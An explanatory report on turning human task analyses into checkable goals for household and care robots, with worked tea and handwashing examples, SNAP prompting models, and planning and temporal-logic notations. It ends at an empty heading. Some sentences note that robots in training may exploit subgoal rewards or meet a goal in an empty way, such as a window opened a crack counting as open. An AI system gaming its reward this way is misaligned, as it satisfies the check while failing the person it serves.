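# Specifying goals for embodied assistants through the structure of human tasks

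## What is a task analysis, and what makes a goal checkable?

A task analysis is a systematic description of what someone must achieve in a piece of work, and how. Human factors specialists, who study how people and equipment work together, have written such descriptions since the 1950s, mostly to train operators and to find where a job is likely to go wrong. Engineers now face a related problem with embodied assistants, which are AI systems that help with physical tasks. Some are robots that do the task themselves, while others watch a person work and prompt them when they miss a step. In both cases, someone has to state what the assistant should achieve clearly enough that another person can tell from the result whether it happened.

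Ordinary requests rarely specify a checkable goal. In June 2026, a household robot in a model apartment in Wuhan was told, "Xiaoguang, please prepare breakfast". It fetched bread, heated some fried chicken in a microwave and served the meal in under eight minutes (Shen and Du, 2026, *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials*). Whether it succeeded depends on what the person wanted to eat, and the request gives no way to check that. The requests to a humanoid in *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) are even vaguer. One is to throw away the milk and juice cartons "that have gone bad", and another is to fetch "my medicine", which is out of the robot's sight at the start. A wrong guess about a carton wastes some juice, but one about the medicine could do real harm.

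Goals can be stated much more exactly. In September 2026 the robot maker Figure rented 30 homes around San Francisco Bay that its robots had never entered, and set a humanoid running its Helix 2.5 model to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. The Chinese outlet 腾讯科技 listed the criteria in *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*. All 13 to 15 toys had to be put away. The towel had to be fully folded and in the basket. The pillows and the corners of the duvet had to lie flat in the top third of the bed. A stranger could use this list to judge whether the robot had made the bed correctly. Figure gave no partial credit and counted any trial in which a person stepped in for safety as a failure. According to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), the robot passed 237 of 420 trials, or 56 percent, and the evaluators did not know which model they were judging.

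### Hierarchical task analysis

Human factors specialists can produce lists of this kind with hierarchical task analysis (HTA). An analyst breaks a goal into subgoals, breaks those down in turn, and writes rules for when each one applies. The psychologist John Annett, who helped create HTA, describes its history and principles in the handbook chapter *Hierarchical Task Analysis* (Annett, 2003).

Annett and others devised hierarchical task analysis (HTA) in the 1960s to train operators in workplaces such as steel mills and petrochemical plants, where automation had cut the physical effort and left people to monitor, diagnose and decide. The older method, time-and-motion study, was of little use there because it recorded the movements of people doing repetitive manual work. *Hierarchical task analysis* (Stanton, 2006) describes how HTA has since been applied to interface design, error prediction,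 workload assessment and the division of labour between people and machines.

An idea about error shaped the method from the beginning. If the parts of a system err independently, the variance of the whole system's error is the sum of the variances of the parts:

$$\sigma_T^2 = \sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \sigma_3^2 + \cdots$$

Suppose one step of a task has errors with a standard deviation of 3 and another has errors with a standard deviation of 1. The total variance is 10. Halving the larger error reduces the total to 3.25, while eliminating the smaller one only reduces it to 9. It is therefore worth finding the worst steps, and HTA is a way to do that. Annett insists that analysis differs from description for this reason, since an analyst wants to find sources of failure and propose cures. However, *Hierarchical Task Analysis*, a short guide for practitioners from the US health research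 agency AHRQ, lists among the method's drawbacks that it is "primarily descriptive instead of analytical". Both can be right, because an analyst who stops after drawing the diagram has produced only a description. Even so, a good description is useful to somebody who wants to give a machine a goal.

Hierarchical task analysis (HTA) starts from goals, whereas earlier methods started from activities. Annett defines a goal as a state of affairs, which can be either an event or a physically observable value of some variable. In a complex job, people reach the same state in different ways, so a list of their actions alone can mislead. Annett complains that analysts slip into writing "do x" when they should write "achieve state x", and then forget to ask how anyone would know that x had worked.

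An analyst can split a goal either into criteria that must all hold at the end, such as arriving at a destination with little effort and no injury, or into subgoals to be met along the way. Annett's unit of analysis is the operation, which has a goal, an input (the circumstances that activate the goal), an action, and feedback (the conditions that show the goal has been met). In the classic example of hammering a nail, a person checks whether the nail is flush, hammers if it isn't, and repeats this until it is. The operations under any one goal should be mutually exclusive and exhaustive, meaning that they don't overlap and together make up the whole goal.

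Rules called plans govern the order. Annett distinguishes three main kinds:

- a fixed sequence (do this, then this);
- a selective rule (if x is the case do this, if y is the case do that);
- time-sharing, where a person has to pursue two or more goals at once or the larger goal fails.

An analyst could keep breaking a task down forever, so they need a rule for stopping. Annett's ultimate rule is to stop once the analysis has all the information its purpose requires. The working version, the *p* × *c* criterion from 1967, is to stop when the probability of failure multiplied by the cost of failure is acceptably low. In practice, analysts often have to estimate both numbers. The right depth also depends on who will do the task, since a complete novice needs far more detail than an experienced operator.

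### A cup of tea with milk

Making tea is a common example in this field. Howe, Chua and colleagues (2022), in *The efficacy of a task model approach to ADL rehabilitation in stroke*, split it into eight sub-actions for a system that guides stroke survivors: adding water to the kettle, boiling it, adding a teabag to the cup, adding the boiled water, adding sugar, adding milk, stirring, and removing the bag. The HTA below presents much the same steps as states to reach, and adds delivering the cup.

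- 0\. The person who asked for tea with milk has it. *Plan 0: 1 and 2 in either order, then 3, 4, 5.*
- 1\. Boiled water is ready. *Plan 1: 1.1, then 1.2.*
  - 1.1. The kettle holds enough water for the cup.
  - 1.2. The water has boiled and the kettle is off.
- 2\. A clean cup holds one teabag.
- 3\. The cup holds brewed tea and no bag. *Plan 3: 3.1, wait four minutes, then 3.2.*
  - 3.1. Boiled water covers the bag, with room left for milk.
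  - 3.2. The bag is out of the cup.
- 4\. The tea contains what the person asked for. *Plan 4: 4.1; if the person wants sugar, 4.2; then 4.3.*
  - 4.1. Milk is in the tea.
  - 4.2. Sugar is in the tea.
  - 4.3. The tea is evenly mixed.
- 5\. The cup stands within the person's reach. *Plan 5: 5.1 and 5.2 together.*
  - 5.1. The cup gets from the counter to the table.
  - 5.2. The cup stays level on the way.

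Plan 1 is a fixed sequence, plan 4 contains a selective rule, and plan 5 is time-sharing, since a cup that arrives empty is no use and neither is a level cup that never leaves the counter. Each item at the bottom of the hierarchy is an operation, and three of them look like this when written out in full:

| Operation | Input | Action | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2. The water has boiled and the kettle is off | The kettle holds cold water | Switch the kettle on | Steam, then the click of the switch |
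| 4.1. Milk is in the tea | The bag is out | Pour milk | The tea turns the shade the person likes |
| 5.2. The cup stays level | The cup leaves the counter | Correct the tilt of the cup | The tea stays below the rim |

Other analysts would draw this differently. The version in Dix, Finlay and colleagues (1993), in *Task Analysis*, has a teapot, a gas stove and several guests, and is the source of the four-minute wait above. People who put milk in first would reject plan 0. Howe and colleagues point out that an HTA usually leaves choice points, where more than one order of steps works, and that when to add milk is a matter of taste. A sensible analyst writes the choice into the plan, because an assistant built on the analyst's personal habit would correct people who were doing nothing wrong.

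Steps are also easy to leave out. *task models*, a set of teaching slides on Alan Dix's website, recommends looking for paired actions. If one step turns the stove off, for example, an earlier step should turn it on. The same check reveals a gap in the tea HTA, because somebody has to take the milk out of the fridge and no subgoal puts it back. *Hierarchical Task Analysis* (2019), a University of Bath blog post that analyses making instant coffee for a project on prompting people through tasks, reports a similar gap in its own analysis, which assumed that the mug, the coffee and the teaspoon were already to hand. Whether these omissions break the rule that subgoals should be exhaustive depends on the wording of the top goal, since the person still gets their tea if nobody puts the milk back.

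The stop rule explains why some branches deserve more detail than others. If a helper forgets the sugar one time in ten, and adding it late takes an extra 20 seconds, the expected loss is two seconds a cup, so that step needs no further analysis. Operation 3.1 involves boiling water, perhaps beside someone with unsteady hands, so even a rare failure could do serious harm. The analyst should break that operation down further, into conditions such as the spout being over the cup, the flow stopping short of the rim, and the kettle being back on its base. The Bath post stops at "pour water into mug" because that seemed simple enough, which is fair for most adults, but a robot also needs some source for the grip and the tilt.

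### What HTA leaves to other methods

The tea HTA covers what an observer could see. Cognitive task analysis (CTA), a family of interview and observation methods, covers the decisions, cues and knowledge behind skilled work. *cognitive task analysis a review* (2006) judges traditional outputs sufficient for a physical step-by-step description but often inadequate for the thinking involved. Skinner, Diller and colleagues (2018), in *Development and application of a multi-modal task analysis to support intelligent tutoring*, needed CTA, and then an extension of it, to build a tutor for robot-assisted surgery, where much of the skill lies in perception and judgement. Annett describes skilled operators in one plant who could not say which cue they used for an important decision. Experimenters blocked one source of information after another and found that the operator was unknowingly relying on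 the sound of the machinery, not the look of the product. An interview alone, or a camera pointed at the operator's hands, would probably have missed this.

HTA also has no list of possible mistakes. Annett says that the method includes no diagnostic categories, so analysts get them from an error taxonomy, a fixed list of kinds of error that they apply to every step. One widely used procedure is SHERPA, the Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach. As *Predicting dispensing errors in community pharmacies* describes it, the analysts classify each step, pick the errors from the list that could plausibly occur there, and record the consequences and any chance of recovery. They then rate how likely and how serious each error is and propose a remedy. The version in *Human reliability analysis of bronchoscope-assisted percutaneous dilatational tracheostomy* has 24 error modes under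 five headings (action, retrieval, checking, selection and communication). For operation 4.1, the action errors are omitting the milk, adding it too early, adding too much, and pouring juice from the carton next to it. Howe and colleagues also distinguish recoverable errors, such as forgetting the milk, from unrecoverable ones, such as adding milk for someone who wanted none. This distinction matters for any system that has to respond in real time.

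Engineers do something similar for care robots. *Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot* divides the task of helping someone dress into segments and lists what the user might do in each segment that could create a hazard. Its method comes from systems safety rather than HTA, but it also requires dividing the task into parts first.

### Policies, rewards and imitation

Many of the robots now entering homes learn without needing such pieces. A robot chooses its movements using a policy, a rule (usually a trained neural network) that turns what the robot observes into its next action. The usual notation is π(*a* | *o*), the probability that the policy gives to action *a* after observation *o*. The observation can include camera images, the robot's joint positions and a spoken or written instruction.

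Engineers have two main ways to train a policy. In reinforcement learning, the policy earns a reward, which is a number paid at each step, and training adjusts the policy to make the expected total as large as possible. In the form given in *RL$^2$-VLA* (2026), that total is

$$R = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} r^t\right]$$

where $r^t$ is the reward at step *t*, and γ, normally a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. A tea robot might earn 1 when the cup reaches the person and 0 at every other moment. With γ at 0.99, a cup that arrives at step 100 is worth about 0.37, so quicker tea pays better. To set up such a reward, someone has to decide what counts as the cup having arrived.

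Imitation does not require that decision. People demonstrate the task, often by steering the robot themselves, and training makes the policy copy them. In end-to-end imitation, one network turns sensor readings directly into movements, with no separately stated goal for each step. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes one layer of an earlier model as "All sensors in, all joints out", which roughly describes end-to-end control. The survey *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) calls this kind of copying the dominant way to train vision-language-action models, which are networks that take in images and an instruction and output robot movements.

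At the 2026 World Robot Conference in Beijing, an employee of a Shenzhen robot maker told the Xinhua reporters 戴 and 张 (2026), in *世界机器人大会现场，TA们“上得厅堂下得厨房”*, that homes differ in layout, furniture and lighting, that the steps of a task vary just as much, and that nobody can write all the rules in advance. This is a serious objection to programming a robot's movements from a task analysis, but a weaker one to using the analysis to judge the result. Figure's criterion for the bed worked in 30 different homes, even though the steps taken to make the bed must have been different in each.

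The standard imitation loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is the average of −log π(*a* | *o*) over the demonstrated actions:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid o_i)$$

Here *N* is the number of demonstrated moments, $o_i$ is the robot's sensor readings at one of them, $a_i$ is the demonstrator's next action, and θ is the network's adjustable numbers. A policy that gave the demonstrator's action a probability of 0.9 receives a penalty of about 0.1 for that moment, which rises to 4.6 if the probability was 0.01. Other versions calculate the penalty differently but still train the policy to match what the demonstrator did. *HyperVLA* (2025) uses the squared difference between the predicted and demonstrated actions, and *Learning Action Priors for Cross-embodiment Robot Manipulation* (2026) lists regression, diffusion and flow matching as alternatives.

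So the loss measures how closely a policy resembles a demonstrator and has no term for the outcome, which here is a cup of tea. If the demonstrator always pours the milk with the right hand, a policy that pours it just as well with the left is heavily penalized, even though the tea is identical. A policy that forgets the milk half the time gets an excellent score if the demonstrator forgot it in half of the recordings.

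A reasonable reply is that a very close copy of demonstrators who nearly always succeed should also succeed. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) supports this reply with theorems. If the learner can represent the expert's policy, minimising log loss on enough data brings the learned policy close to the expert's behaviour, and the paper derives a performance guarantee from that closeness. But the guarantee is relative to the expert, so the learned policy also copies the expert's mistakes. Real policies are also imperfect copies, and their small errors can grow over a long task.

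In *LangForce* (2026), researchers trained a standard robot model with the instructions hidden. Across 24 simulated household tasks, it succeeded 44.6 percent of the time, against 47.8 percent for the same model with instructions. The test scenes looked so much like the training scenes that the image alone was nearly enough to determine the right movement. This was one model in familiar surroundings, so the result does not show that imitation-trained robots ignore instructions in general. It does mean that a respectable success rate is weak evidence that a model has learned what the person asked for.

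### Four tests for a goal

In this report, a goal is checkable if someone states its tests in advance, a checker can observe whether they hold, different checkers reach the same verdict, and passing the tests is enough for what the person wanted. This is a working definition, not an industry standard, but it stays close to Annett's method. Before gathering any detail, Annett's analyst should get everyone with a stake in the job to agree on an answer to the question "What objective evidence will show that this goal has been attained?" If they have no answer, Annett thinks the validity of the whole analysis is in doubt. Adams, Rogers and Fisk report in *Guidelines for Training Functional Task Analysis* that novices rarely stated such criteria unprompted, and that some left them out even after instruction.

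Stating the test in advance stops a checker from fitting the standard to whatever the robot did. Robotics benchmarks already work this way. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) defines a task as an instruction, an environment and a success predicate, which is a function that returns 1 if the state of the world satisfies the instruction and 0 if it does not. *BEHAVIOR* (2021) defines each household activity by two logical conditions, one that is true at the start and one that must be true at the end. Neither definition depends on how the robot was trained. A test written in advance also doesn't have to dictate the method. In one task from *Robocasa-Mem* (2026), the robot may put sugar in either of two cups, and the evaluator later checks that it chose the same cup again.

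Observability is mostly a matter of thresholds. *BEHAVIOR-1K* (2024) describes a problem in its predecessor, where opening a window a crack changed its status from "not open" to "open" and completed the activity, although hardly anyone would call that window open. The simulator could observe the window's state, but the threshold was too low. *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging* (2025) sets a more sensible threshold for wiping a whiteboard, giving full marks only when at least 90 percent of the text is gone.

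Even with a threshold, two people may disagree about whether a result is 88 or 92 percent. *RoboDojo* (2026) has three evaluators independently score every real-world trial without knowing which policy they are watching. It averages their scores, publishes the videos and allows appeals. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) assigns each task to a single scorer to remove variation between scorers. This makes comparisons between policies fairer, but it doesn't show whether a second scorer would have agreed. Having three independent scores per trial makes it possible to measure how much scorers disagree.

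Sufficiency is the hardest of the four because it concerns things that nobody thought to write down. *HABIT* (2026), a dataset for robots that work alongside people, requires the right object in the right place, and each of the robot's subtasks must also follow the agreed workflow and avoid any collision with the person or contact with what they are holding. A single lapse fails the whole trial. Annett's traveller, similarly, has to arrive uninjured. Figure's criteria cover part of this through the rule on safety interventions, but a robot that put away fifteen toys and scratched the floor would still pass under the criteria as reported.

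"Tea is made" passes only some of the same tests. Someone can state it in advance, but a checker can see only that there is liquid in the cup, not whether it has brewed. Checkers will disagree about whether a cup with the bag still in it counts. The phrase also leaves out the milk, the temperature, the person's reach and the state of the kettle, so a cold cup of black tea on the far counter might qualify. Details from the HTA help repair the goal: *Within ten minutes of the request, a cup of tea with milk and no bag stands within the person's reach, hotter than 60 °C; the kettle is off, nothing has spilled, and nobody had to step in.* The numbers are illustrative, but a checker could test them with a thermometer and a clock, and two strangers would nearly always agree on the rest. Meeting this goal may still not be sufficient, because it omits the shade of brown the person likes, which was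 hard to observe and may be what they care about most.

The imitation loss is clearly better than "tea is made" on three counts: engineers fix the formula and the recordings before training, anyone with the data can compute the loss, and any two people who do so will get the same number. It fails on sufficiency because it measures closeness to a demonstrator, whereas the person wanted a drink, and no adjustment of the formula would fix this. It also can't be used to judge a particular cup of tea. In a real kitchen, nobody has demonstrated the correct movement for that moment, so there is nothing to compare the robot's movement with.

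A robot trained by imitation can still be tested, because testing is separate from training. The success rates in *LangForce* came from running the trained policies and checking what they had accomplished. *RealDexUMI* (2026) likewise counts a trial as a success only if the robot completes the final goal within the time limit. The same tea test could be given to a robot that learned by copying, a robot that learned from rewards, or a human carer.

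A final test cannot show where a robot went wrong. Figure's robot failed 183 of its 420 trials, and under all-or-nothing scoring a robot that left one toy under the sofa gets the same zero as one that never found the basket. For that reason, *RealDexUMI* also records subgoals in the order the task requires, and credits a later subgoal only if the robot has completed all the earlier ones. *Robocasa-Mem* reports the average success rate over a task's stages alongside the rate for the whole task. The *RealDexUMI* list is already a rough task analysis, because its subgoals have a fixed order and an observer can check each one.

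## How can a task analysis become a goal that a machine can test?

An ordered list of subgoals is enough to score a robot after a trial. An assistant that works alongside a person needs more than this list because it must judge from noisy sensors which subgoals are already met and decide whether to help with the rest. The SyNdetic Assistance Process (SNAP) is a method for turning a task analysis into such an assistant. Researchers in computing, psychology and occupational therapy developed it around 2010, mainly for people with dementia, who may get stuck partway through an everyday task.

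### From videotape to prompts

The raw material is video. Hoey, Monk and colleagues, in *SN̈AP*, started from two recordings of a woman with Alzheimer's disease, whom they call JF, making tea in her own kitchen. They analysed the recordings with Interaction Unit (IU) analysis, a form of task analysis that lists each action together with what has to be true, both in the room and in the person's mind, before it can happen. The result is a table with one row per interaction unit. The third row is about opening the box of teabags:

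- *Goals:* a cup of tea and, for now, a teabag in the cup.
- *Task states:* the cup is empty on the work surface, and the box is closed.
- *Abilities:* recalling that the box contains teabags, and seeing that a closed box can open.
- *Behaviour:* open the box.

Most of this matches Annett's operation, with the task states as the input, the behaviour as the action, and the task states in the next row (the box is open) as the feedback. The IU table adds the abilities, which involve recalling a fact or a step, recognising an object, or perceiving an affordance (something that an object allows a person to do). An HTA would record that JF has to open the box. The IU table also records what might stop her, which an assistant could help with.

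Software then converts the table into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model for choosing actions when sensors give only unreliable evidence of the true state. A POMDP has a set of states *s*, sensor readings *o*, actions *a* and rewards. It also has two sets of probabilities: Pr(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) for how actions change the state, and Pr(*o* | *s*) for what the sensors report in each state. The system keeps a belief *b*, which gives a probability to every possible state, and revises it after each action and reading:

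$$b'(s') \propto \Pr(o \mid s') \sum_s \Pr(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)$$

As Grześ, Hoey and colleagues (2014), in *Relational Approach to Knowledge Engineering for POMDP-based Assistance Systems*, describe it, SNAP splits the state into three parts that follow the columns of the table. *T* is the state of the task, *B* is what the person has just done, and *Y* is the person's current abilities. With *A* for the system's prompt, the probabilities factor like this:

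$$\Pr(Y', B', T' \mid Y, B, T, A) = \Pr(Y' \mid Y, A)\;\Pr(B' \mid B, Y', T)\;\Pr(T' \mid T, B')$$

A prompt can change the person's abilities. Those abilities and the state of the room determine what the person is likely to do, and the person's actions change the room. The prompt has no direct effect on the kettle or the tap, so the system can reach its goal only by helping the person act.

The software creates a prompt for every ability in the table, so nobody has to design the set. If JF can't pick out the cup, the matching prompt might be a light shone on it. Each prompt makes the person more likely to regain the ability. In the handwashing model, a person who has failed to recognise that the tap is off has a 50 percent chance of recognising it at the next step without help, and a 95 percent chance after a prompt. The model uses 95 percent for every ability, which looks more like a default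 than a measurement. A technician separately lists the sensors, what each one is evidence for, and how often each is wrong.

### Handwashing in ten rows

The main case study follows a designer called SC, an electrical engineer with no formal training in decision theory. SC watched videos of people with dementia washing their hands with a caregiver's help, and entered the analysis into an online database. The handwashing analysis used eight videos of six people. This is SC's final table in plainer words:

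| Row | Task states | Ability needed | Behaviour | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hands dirty, tap off | Recognise that the tap is off | Turn on tap | 0.65 |
| 2 | Hands dirty, tap off | See that hands can be soaped | Lather hands | 0.35 |
| 3 | Hands soapy, tap off | Recognise that the tap is off | Turn on tap | 1 |
| 4 | Hands dirty, tap on | See that hands can be soaped | Lather hands | 1 |
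| 5 | Hands soapy, tap on | See that hands can be rinsed | Rinse hands | 1 |
| 6 | Hands clean and wet, tap on | Recognise that the tap is on | Turn off tap | 0.2 |
| 7 | Hands clean and wet, tap on | See that hands can be dried | Dry hands | 0.8 |
| 8 | Hands clean and wet, tap off | See that hands can be dried | Dry hands | 1 |
| 9 | Hands clean and dry, tap on | Recognise that the tap is on | Turn off tap | 1 |
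| 10 | Hands clean and dry, tap off | See that the task can end | Finish | 1 |

The last row is a virtual step that marks the end of the task, when the hands are clean and dry and the tap is closed. The probabilities let the model allow for two behaviours that both make sense, such as turning on the tap before or after reaching for the soap.

Two automatic checks helped SC get this far. One finds pairs of rows with the same behaviour where one row covers the other. SC had written one row for drying hands when they are clean and wet, and another for doing so when the tap is also off. The broader row made the narrower one redundant, so SC added "tap on" to the broader row.

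The other check looks for situations where more than one behaviour applies. SC's initial table had only six rows. One had the person lather when their hands were dirty, and another had them turn on the tap when it was off, but neither covered the case where both conditions held. The software expanded the rows to cover every overlap, and SC then had to supply the probabilities. Two of the generated rows undid progress towards the goal, and removing them left the ten rows above. These checks are useful, but they only test whether the table is consistent, so a table that left out soap could pass both.

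SC also had to set the rewards. Following the developers' advice, SC gave 15 for finishing the task and 3 for clean hands, and set a penalty for each prompt because the system should let people manage alone where they can. The penalty was 1 for recognition prompts, since being asked about an obvious object can be intrusive, and 0.5 for affordance prompts.

In simulation, the system then needlessly prompted the person to finish, although it put the probability that they had already finished at 93 percent. The software displays the value of every action, meaning the total reward expected to follow it. The prompt's value was 350.456, against 350.349 for doing nothing. These totals are so large only because the model keeps giving the reward for as long as the finished state lasts. A 7 percent chance of missing that reward slightly outweighed the prompt's penalty of 0.5. When SC raised the penalty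 to 0.55, the system no longer gave the prompt.

An engineer with no background in POMDPs could find and fix the fault by reading two numbers, which is useful, but 0.55 is not a standard that a caregiver could check. SC's real requirement was that the system should not prompt people who have finished. Instead of that rule, the model contains a cost that SC adjusted until the simulation looked right. When SC later tried the system at a real sink, it announced the end of the task twice, the second time after SC had walked away from the basin. Grześ and colleagues suggest raising the cost again.

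That trial at the sink was the only live test of the handwashing model, and SC, the designer, played a person with dementia. The other tests were simulations in which an imaginary client forgot every step but responded to prompts. Grześ and colleagues say they were testing whether people can specify such models, not whether the models help clients. The University of Waterloo's project page has a similar demonstration for making tea, in which a volunteer had instructions to wait for a prompt before each step. These tests show that a system can produce sensible prompts for someone whose behaviour fits the model. Researchers have tested COACH, an earlier camera-based handwashing assistant, with people who have dementia.

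The best evidence for SNAP is the labour it saves. A biomedical engineer with limited experience of POMDPs took about six hours to code a factory task, packing a "chocolate first aid kit", from five videos of a worker with Down's syndrome. The engineer divided the task into six steps and used HTA to break each of them down further. This produced six POMDPs, each with about 5,000 states, 24 observations and 6 actions. The earlier handwashing model, which is smaller, took experts more than six months to build by hand. The comparison somewhat overstates the saving, because the six hours don't include developing the database and the software, and the early team was also working out how such a model should look. Even so, a caregiver's organisation could plausibly spare six hours per task, but not six months.

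The savings come from strong assumptions. SNAP assumes that a person who doesn't take the expected step must lack an ability, so it can't represent someone who has changed their mind. It also assumes that only the client can alter the world, so it can't account for a husband who switches off the kettle. A catch-all behaviour called "other" lets the belief recover when sensor readings conflict with the model, for instance when somebody picks up the soap again after rinsing.

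### Three plan types in formal notation

Handwashing fits in one table, but longer tasks need the rules that HTA calls plans. For making tea, Hoey and colleagues gave each of five subgoals its own POMDP and a list of the subgoals that must come before it. A controller runs one POMDP at a time and switches when the current subgoal is complete to within some threshold, or when a new sensor reading belongs to a different subgoal. JF can therefore complete the subgoals in any order that satisfies their prerequisites. If she reaches for the kettle early, the controller switches to the kettle subgoal if its prerequisites are complete, and otherwise to the first prerequisite.

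This controller belongs to one project. Planning and verification tools use more general languages, and Annett's three plan types all have counterparts in them.

**Fixed sequences.** In the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), the standard language for planning problems, a domain file lists the possible actions, with the preconditions each one needs and the effects it has. A problem file lists the objects, the starting state and the goal. The second step of plan 1 in the tea analysis would be:

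*Boil the water.* Precondition: the kettle is filled. Effect: the water has boiled and the kettle is off.

The plan needs no separate rule about order, because a planner cannot use this action until another action has filled the kettle. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the general condition for a valid plan. Each action $a_t$ must be applicable in the state $s_t$ and lead to the next state $s_{t+1} = \gamma(s_t, a_t)$, and the final state must satisfy the goal. A checker can step through a proposed plan and either prove that it reaches the goal or point to the action that fails.

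Sometimes a planner can also prove that no plan exists. In *Bridging Values and Behavior*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built an agent for a simulated household in which a language model proposes subgoals and a planner tests them. They treat "no plan found" as proof that a subgoal is unreachable, but the proof holds only for the world as the files describe it. Jiang and colleagues describe a delivery problem in which a language model omitted the fact that two places are connected. The truck couldn't move, so the planner found no solution to an ordinary delivery.

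The opposite mistake, leaving a necessary condition out of the goal, is easier to miss. If the goal requires boiled water but doesn't require the kettle to be off, a plan that leaves the kettle on is valid. Zhang and colleagues instruct their language model to name only lasting results, such as a full cup, and to leave out intermediate states, such as a running tap. That keeps the subgoals short, but someone still has to add the condition that the tap is off at the end.

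**Selective rules.** A rule such as "if the person wants sugar, add it" needs a branch. Behaviour trees, which are common in robotics and computer games, provide one. A robot runs the tree from the top, and each part of it returns success or failure. A *sequence* succeeds if all its parts succeed in order, and a *fallback* tries its parts in turn until one succeeds. Plan 4 might look like this:

*Sequence:* milk is in the tea → *fallback:* (no sugar wanted, or sugar is in the tea) → the tea is mixed.

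With so few conditions, a checker can test every combination and prove exactly which cups of tea pass. This exposes a fault, because the "no sugar wanted" branch still succeeds when the robot adds sugar for a person who wants none. The fallback should require either that the person wants sugar and the tea contains it, or that the person doesn't want sugar and the tea contains none.

A reward machine expresses the same rule in a form suited to training. It is a small diagram of stages in which some moves between stages earn a reward. For plan 4, the stages would be *waiting for milk*, *waiting for sugar* (which the machine skips if nobody wants any) and *waiting for mixing*, with a reward of 1 at the end. Because the number of stages is finite, a checker can follow every path and prove that none reaches the reward without milk. It can also prove that no loop gives a reward twice, which matters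 because robots in training may exploit rewards for subgoals.

Software can also learn branches from examples. Shao, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Lifting Traces to Logic*, criticise systems that turn a successful run into a fixed script, such as "open the fridge, pick up the apple", which breaks when the apple is somewhere else. Their method infers a graph with explicit conditions, so after the robot opens the fridge, it checks for the apple and searches elsewhere if it isn't there. If the search fails, the graph ends at a failure node that reports which condition did not hold, so a person can see why the robot stopped.

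**Time-sharing.** When two goals have to hold together, the most natural language is linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, explain the main ones. ◇φ means that φ holds at some time, □φ means that it holds at all times, and φ 𝒰 ψ means that ψ holds at some time and φ holds until then. In plan 5, the cup has to travel to the table and stay level on the way:

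$$\text{level} \;\,\mathcal{U}\;\, \text{on table}$$

A level cup that never leaves the counter fails because "on table" never becomes true. A cup that tips over halfway fails because "level" stops being true too soon. Given a formula like this and a model of the robot, software can compute a controller under which every run from a given set of starting states satisfies the formula. This is a much stronger guarantee than passing 20 trials. But it applies only to the model, and it depends on which states are labeled "level". If those include states where a little tea spills into the saucer, the controller can spill tea and still satisfy the formula.

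LTL can also express order, though the formulas are easy to get wrong. The formula ◇(brewed ∧ ◇milk) is true if the milk goes in after the tea has brewed, but it is also true if the milk goes in first, because that milk is still in the cup afterwards. To rule out early milk, the analyst has to write (¬milk 𝒰 brewed) ∧ ◇milk, which means that there is no milk until the tea has brewed, and some milk eventually. If the analyst uses "no bag in the cup" instead of "brewed", the first half is true from the start, since an empty cup has no bag in it.

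Plain LTL also can't measure time. It can't express the four-minute wait in plan 3, and a tea that hasn't arrived after an hour has not yet violated "eventually". *T3 Planner* (Li and Zhao, 2025) uses signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL that can express deadlines and durations as well as orderings, branches and prerequisites. With time in seconds, ◇<sub>[0,600]</sub> delivered requires the tea to arrive within ten minutes, so a checker that tracks time can detect when the robot has failed.

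All of this relies on subgoals that name states of the world. In *Hierarchical Goal Networks for Adaptive AI Systems*, Roberts, Hiatt and colleagues contrast two ways to build a hierarchy for a planner. A hierarchical task network breaks a named task into smaller named tasks, much like a recipe, and the names need not refer to anything a sensor could detect. A hierarchical goal network breaks a goal into states, such as having each ingredient before starting to cook. The two are equally expressive in theory if the task network may also refer to states. Roberts and colleagues still prefer goals, partly because a tool can verify that the system reached or maintained a state. Annett likewise advised analysts who wrote "do x" to name a goal state instead.

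### Goals written by caregivers

SNAP's developers hoped that caregivers and relatives would eventually specify their own assistants. *Goal-Oriented End-User Programming of Robots* (Porfirio, Roberts and Hiatt, 2024) describes a similar attempt, a tablet app called Polaris for instructing a robot. The user draws a *goal automaton*, a diagram whose nodes contain the states to achieve and whose lines give the order and any conditions for moving on. A planner then fills in the actions, which most such tools have the user list.

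The main example is a caregiver who wants a robot to bring lunch to a resident of a care home. The residents have to eat in their rooms, but this one usually spends midday in the recreation area. The caregiver draws a node for *resident alerted to lunchtime*. If the resident acknowledges the alert, the next node requires a full tray on the resident's table, and the last one sends the robot home. If someone dismisses the alert, the robot goes home at once. The planner turns the lunch branch into ten actions, including grabbing an empty tray and requesting food, and the caregiver can review them before starting the robot.

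The caregiver doesn't have to know how the robot fetches a tray, and another person could check every node. Still, the automaton doesn't quite match what the caregiver meant. The caregiver's rule is that the resident should be in the room, but the automaton only checks that the resident has acknowledged the alert. If the resident acknowledges it and doesn't go to the room, the robot will meet every goal by delivering lunch to an empty room.

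Porfirio and colleagues tested Polaris with 32 people recruited from the US Naval Research Laboratory rather than care homes. Each participant had ten minutes to make a robot help tidy up after a dinner party. The robot had to bring a dirty cup and plate to the sink, then put them away after the participant had washed them. Only 14 of the 32 produced a correct or nearly correct plan. A plan could fail, for example, by not telling the robot to wait until the clean dishes were on the drying rack. In interviews, some participants said they found it hard to think in terms of goals rather than actions.

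Seeing the robot's planned actions seemed to help. Plans from the 17 participants who had access to this view would have left significantly less work for a person than plans from the 15 who did not, although the proportions who produced good plans were similar (eight of 17 and six of 15). Within the group with access, the eight people who used the view as intended averaged 3.6 out of 4 for plan quality, and the four who ignored it averaged 0.75. People chose whether to use the view, so this difference may partly reflect who was more comfortable with robots. Plan quality also rose with familiarity with robots, which is discouraging for a tool aimed at caregivers.

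### Language models as translators

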